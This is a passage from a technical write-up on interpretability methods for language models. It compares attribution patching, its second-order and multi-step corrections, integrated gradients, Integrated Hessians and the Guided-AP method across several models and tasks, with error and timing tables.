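One task is indirect object identification (IOI), the earlier test of naming the right person in a sentence about two people. The patched activations come from a second prompt with the names swapped. In the factual task, the model completes a statement of fact, and the second prompt replaces the token at position 3 with a random token from the vocabulary. In a third task, the model completes a date range with a later year, and the second prompt again contains a random token.

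The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The multi-step correction divides the patch into five equal steps and applies the second-order formula at the start of each.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
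| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | |

On IOI, five steps remove more than 80% of the error in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and doubles the error, as in the exponential example. Five steps bring it just below the error of the plain gradient. On factual recall, most of the error remains even after five steps.

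Zhang and Wang also report that one step reduces the error on attention heads by 72% to 90%, but these are medians over all heads, most of which matter little. On the five most important heads, one step removes only a third of the error in GPT-2 on IOI and 5% in Llama on factual recall. An experimenter looking for the components behind a behavior should expect gains closer to those in the table.

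In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4 (counting from zero) detects repeated names, and patching it has an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 would miss it. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Over all 144 heads, however, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects hardly changed, from 0.568 to 0.567. On the later-year task, the estimates identified 70% of GPT-2's top five heads before the five-step correction and 83% after it.

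### A neuron's own curvature and the network's

A correction that needs less computation uses only the second derivative of the patched neuron's activation function, which is known in closed form. Zhang and Wang tested this on MLP neurons, patching the pre-activation $z$ and adding $\tfrac12\varphi''(z)\delta^2$ to the estimate. The error exceeded 750%, far worse than with no correction. The neuron's own curvature also had a correlation of only 0.04 with the much larger curvature of the full network. Zhang and Wang take both results as evidence that the error arises mainly after the patched component.

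That experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. Write $u = \varphi(z)$ for the neuron's output. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{dM}{du}\,\varphi''(z) + \frac{d^2M}{du^2}\,\varphi'(z)^2 .$$

The first term is the neuron's own contribution, and it includes the factor $dM/du$, the neuron's influence on the score. The tested correction omits that factor, so it adds a change in the neuron's output to a change in the score. Suppose a GELU neuron's input moves from 0 to 0.5, its influence is 0.01, and everything after it is linear. The true effect is 0.0035, and the gradient gives 0.0025. Adding $\tfrac12\varphi''(z)\delta^2$ to the gradient estimate gives 0.102, about 30 times the true effect. Multiplying that term by 0.01 before adding it gives 0.0035. The low correlation may have the same cause, since neurons differ greatly in their influence.

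Another measurement by Zhang and Wang is evidence against their conclusion. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35% when they patched pre-activations and 4% when they patched the same kind of neuron after its activation function. In Pythia-2.8B, the errors were 35% and 6%. The two kinds of patch differ only in whether they include the neuron's own curvature, so that curvature probably causes much of the error for pre-activations. Their conclusion is safer for attention heads, because a head's output goes directly into a linear projection and all the curvature comes later.

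### A score for unreliable estimates

Dividing the quadratic term by the gradient's estimate gives a measure of how far to trust that estimate, which Zhang and Wang call the reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|} .$$

Despite the name, a high score means low reliability. When the cubic remainder is small, $\tilde R$ is close to attribution patching's error divided by its estimate. For the head in layer 4, $\tilde R$ is $0.230/0.174 = 1.32$, so the correction is larger than the estimate it corrects.

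Zhang and Wang used the score to look for estimates that were off by more than 50% on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of them but flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones were that far off. For a move from $x = 1$ to zero, the function $1 - e^{-5x}$ has a score of 2.5, which is a clear warning. But the score can miss errors when a ReLU function is flat at the starting point, because the quadratic term there is zero.

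One proposal is to compute the score for every component and correct only those above a threshold. In GPT-2 on IOI, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the gain from correcting every component and used 28% of the compute. But the score contains the same Hessian-vector product as the one-step correction, so anyone who has computed the score exactly already has the correction and can apply it everywhere without further computation. The score saves work only when an experimenter uses it to choose components for a method that takes more compute, such as the multi-step correction or an exact patch.

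### The multi-step correction as a path integral

Let $g(t) = \nabla M(a + t\delta)\cdot\delta$ be the rate at which the score changes along the straight path. The exact effect of the patch is the area under $g$ between 0 and 1, which is also what integrated gradients computes for a single component. The derivative of $g$ is $\delta^\top H\delta$, so the one-step estimate is

$$g(0) + \tfrac12\,g'(0),$$

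the area under the tangent line to $g$ at the start. With $K$ steps, the method draws a new tangent line at the start of each step and adds up the areas. It therefore integrates the same gradient along the same path as integrated gradients, and differs only in the rule for approximating the integral. Its error is at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert^3/(6K^2)$, whereas a sum of gradients taken at one end of each step has an error that shrinks only like $1/K$.

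A plain gradient taken at the midpoint of each step needs one backward pass instead of the second-order formula's two, and for small steps its error is about a quarter as large. The table compares the rules using equal compute for $1 - e^{-5x}$ from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$, where the true change is 0.993.

| Backward passes | Multi-step correction | Gradient at the middle of each step | Gradient at the end of each step |
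|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −7.5 | 0.775 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.766 |
| 20 | 0.947 | 0.991 | 0.874 |
| 40 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.932 |

Second derivatives therefore offer no advantage in themselves if an experimenter is willing to evaluate several points on the path. Zhang and Wang's comparison at ten backward passes per head is consistent with this. Five correction steps and ten steps of integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine combinations of model and task, and the correction was better by 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points on the other two.

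They also claim a larger advantage on IOI in Pythia-410M, where the five-step correction had an error of 18.0%, compared with 18.5% for integrated gradients with 35 steps, and used less than a third of the compute. But integrated gradients with ten steps had a lower error than either, 17.3%, and used the same compute as the five-step correction. Surprisingly, going from ten steps to 35 made integrated gradients less accurate.

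### Why factual recall resists correction

On factual recall, integrated gradients for a single head gives a poor estimate of the exact effect of patching that head. Its errors are 63.9% in Pythia-410M, 40.6% in Gemma-2-2B and 32.0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the five-step correction's errors are within half a percentage point of these. When two different rules for the same integral agree this closely, both have usually converged. But the integral equals the exact effect, so if both had converged, their errors should be small.

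The score may have a jump so narrow that both rules miss it, since a random token can put the model on a different plateau from the original prompt. This explanation is less plausible for a single head, which usually contributes only a small part of the residual stream. Alternatively, the path and the exact patch may not match, for instance in numerical precision or in how the experiment averages effects over prompts. Integrating a few heads with hundreds of steps and comparing each total with its exact effect would help distinguish these explanations. A discrepancy that persists as the number of steps grows would suggest a mismatch rather than a missed jump.

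The random token seems a more likely obstacle than factual recall itself. In a separate experiment, Zhang and Wang replaced one landmark with another, as in "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Colosseum is located in". The one-step correction then reduced the mean absolute error over all heads by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because they cover all heads instead of the top five.

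### Integrated Hessians

Second derivatives can also show which inputs act together. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, proposed Integrated Hessians for this purpose. An integrated-gradients attribution $\phi_i(x)$ is itself a differentiable function of the input, so one can apply integrated gradients to it and ask how much of $\phi_i$ is due to input $j$. With $d = x - x'$, the result for two different inputs is

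$$\Gamma_{ij} = d_i d_j\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha\beta\, d\big)\,d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

All the $\Gamma_{ij}$, including those with $i = j$, add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Janizek and colleagues found that, in a transformer that classifies film reviews, the word "painfully" counted against a review, but its interaction with "funny" in "painfully funny" counted strongly in favor.

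Zhang and Wang compared this method with their own, and on GPT-2's IOI task its error was 10.2%. The reason lies in the weight $\alpha\beta$. If the Hessian is constant, $\alpha\beta$ integrates to 1/4, so the second-derivative terms for all pairs sum to $\tfrac14 d^\top Hd$, half of what the second-order estimate needs. The other quarter is in an extra first-order part of the terms with $i = j$:

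$$\sum_i d_i\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha\beta\,d\big)\,d\alpha\,d\beta = \nabla f(x')\cdot d + \tfrac14\,d^\top Hd .$$

The full Integrated Hessians method is therefore exact for a quadratic function. Adding only its second-derivative part to an ordinary gradient applies half the correction, which fits the 10.2% result, close to halfway between the 18.1% of attribution patching and the 3.0% of the five-step correction. This is more a misuse of the method than a defect in it, since the method is meant to divide up interactions.

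Integrated Hessians can also credit single inputs with part of an interaction. For $f = x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the two interaction terms total 1/2 and each input gets another 1/4 on its own, even though neither input has any effect while the other is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, correct this by first measuring the effects of single inputs and pairs directly. The interaction of a pair is the output with both inputs present, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the output at the baseline. In the example, this assigns the full output of 1 to the interaction. They then use Integrated Hessians to divide only the remainder, which involves three or more inputs.

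Neither Integrated Hessians nor the second-order correction works directly on a ReLU network, because its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with the softplus function $\tfrac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z})$ after training. If a patch moves a ReLU neuron's input from −1 to 1, its output rises by 1, but the gradient and the quadratic term at −1 are both zero. Softplus also rises by exactly 1, whatever the value of $\beta$. The one-step estimate is 0.93 with $\beta = 1$ but only 0.001 with $\beta = 10$, because the bend is then too narrow to noticeably affect the derivatives at −1. A small $\beta$ makes the estimate accurate, but for a network that differs more from the original. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of points required by Integrated Hessians for a given accuracy grows at most with the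 square of $\beta$.

### The cost of one component at a time

Correcting components one by one takes more compute than measuring their effects exactly, because a Hessian-vector product for one component requires a forward pass and two backward passes, while an exact patch requires only a forward pass. The correction can reduce compute only if it handles many components at once.

Zhang and Wang describe such a shortcut. They estimate that ten-step integrated gradients for each head of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 GPU-days per task, and report 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the one-step correction. They explain the difference by computing one Hessian-vector product for the joint change in all components and reading off each component's part. For component $i$ that part is

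$$\delta_i^\top\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j ,$$

which includes its interactions with every other component, while the effect of patching it alone depends only on $\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\delta_i$. In the earlier example of $M = x_1x_2$ patched from $(1,1)$ to $(0,0)$, the gradient's estimate of −1 is exact for each input alone. The shortcut adds 0.5 to it, giving −0.5, the same share as on the shared path of integrated gradients. The correction thus spoils an exact answer to one question while answering another.

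*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, the October 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, includes a table of timings for individual corrections on IOI in Gemma-2-9B, whose MLP layers have 14,336 neurons each. Each partial method corrects only the neurons with the largest gradient estimates. The reported error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

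| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| One-step correction, 256 neurons | 1.32% | 19 |
| Five-step correction, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients with 4 points, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 74 |
| Exact patching, largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Exact patching, all neurons | 0 | 125 |

Patching all 14,336 neurons exactly took less time than applying the five-step correction to 256 of them, partly because a GPU can run many patches in one batch, while the Hessian-vector products ran one after another. The similar errors in the middle rows are weak evidence of how accurate the corrections are, because most of the remaining error comes from neurons that none of these methods were applied to.

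Random probes can also estimate every component's curvature from shared Hessian-vector products. Each probe assigns every component $i$ a random sign $z_i$, computes one Hessian-vector product for the combined change, and multiplies entry $i$ of the result by $z_i$. On average, the interactions between components cancel, leaving each component's own curvature. But with many components, the estimates are very noisy. For the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on IOI, Zhang and colleagues found that the typical size of the noise in one probe was 77 times the curvature. Averaging over $R$ probes divides the noise by $\sqrt R$, so reducing it to the size of the curvature would take about 6,000 probes, which is more computation than calculating all 1,152 curvatures separately.

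### Learning the errors from exact measurements

Exact measurements take little compute compared with Hessian-vector products, so Zhang and colleagues use a few of them to correct the unmeasured estimates. Their method, Guided-AP, works because the errors of attribution patching on one prompt tend to have the same sign. It uses 64 of 256 exact patches to measure a random sample of neurons, spread evenly over large and small estimates. It adds the median error of this sample to every unmeasured estimate, and uses the other 192 patches to replace the largest estimates with exact values.

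In the table's comparison, Guided-AP reached an error of 0.95% in 2.7 seconds. In the main tests on Gemma-2-9B, its mean error was 17% lower on IOI, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject-verb agreement than when the same computing time was used to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. The reductions in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B were between 11% and 24%. The median error used for the shift must come from a random sample, because when it came from the neurons with the largest estimates, the shift increased the total error in eight of nine settings.

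This version adds the same number to every unmeasured estimate, which cannot change their order, so it improves the sizes of the estimates more than the ranking. Both Guided-AP and the simpler use of exact patches already identified nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

A second version learns a separate correction for each attention head from 50 earlier prompts and applies it to the head's average effect on new prompts. On factual completion, it reduced the error of these averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, without any exact measurement on the new prompts. Zhang and colleagues project that where the correction helps, it saves as much computation as learning it required after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. They suspect this happened because the training measurements came disproportionately from prompts on which a head's estimate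 was large, so the recorded errors were not typical of the head. A correction to an average helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large.
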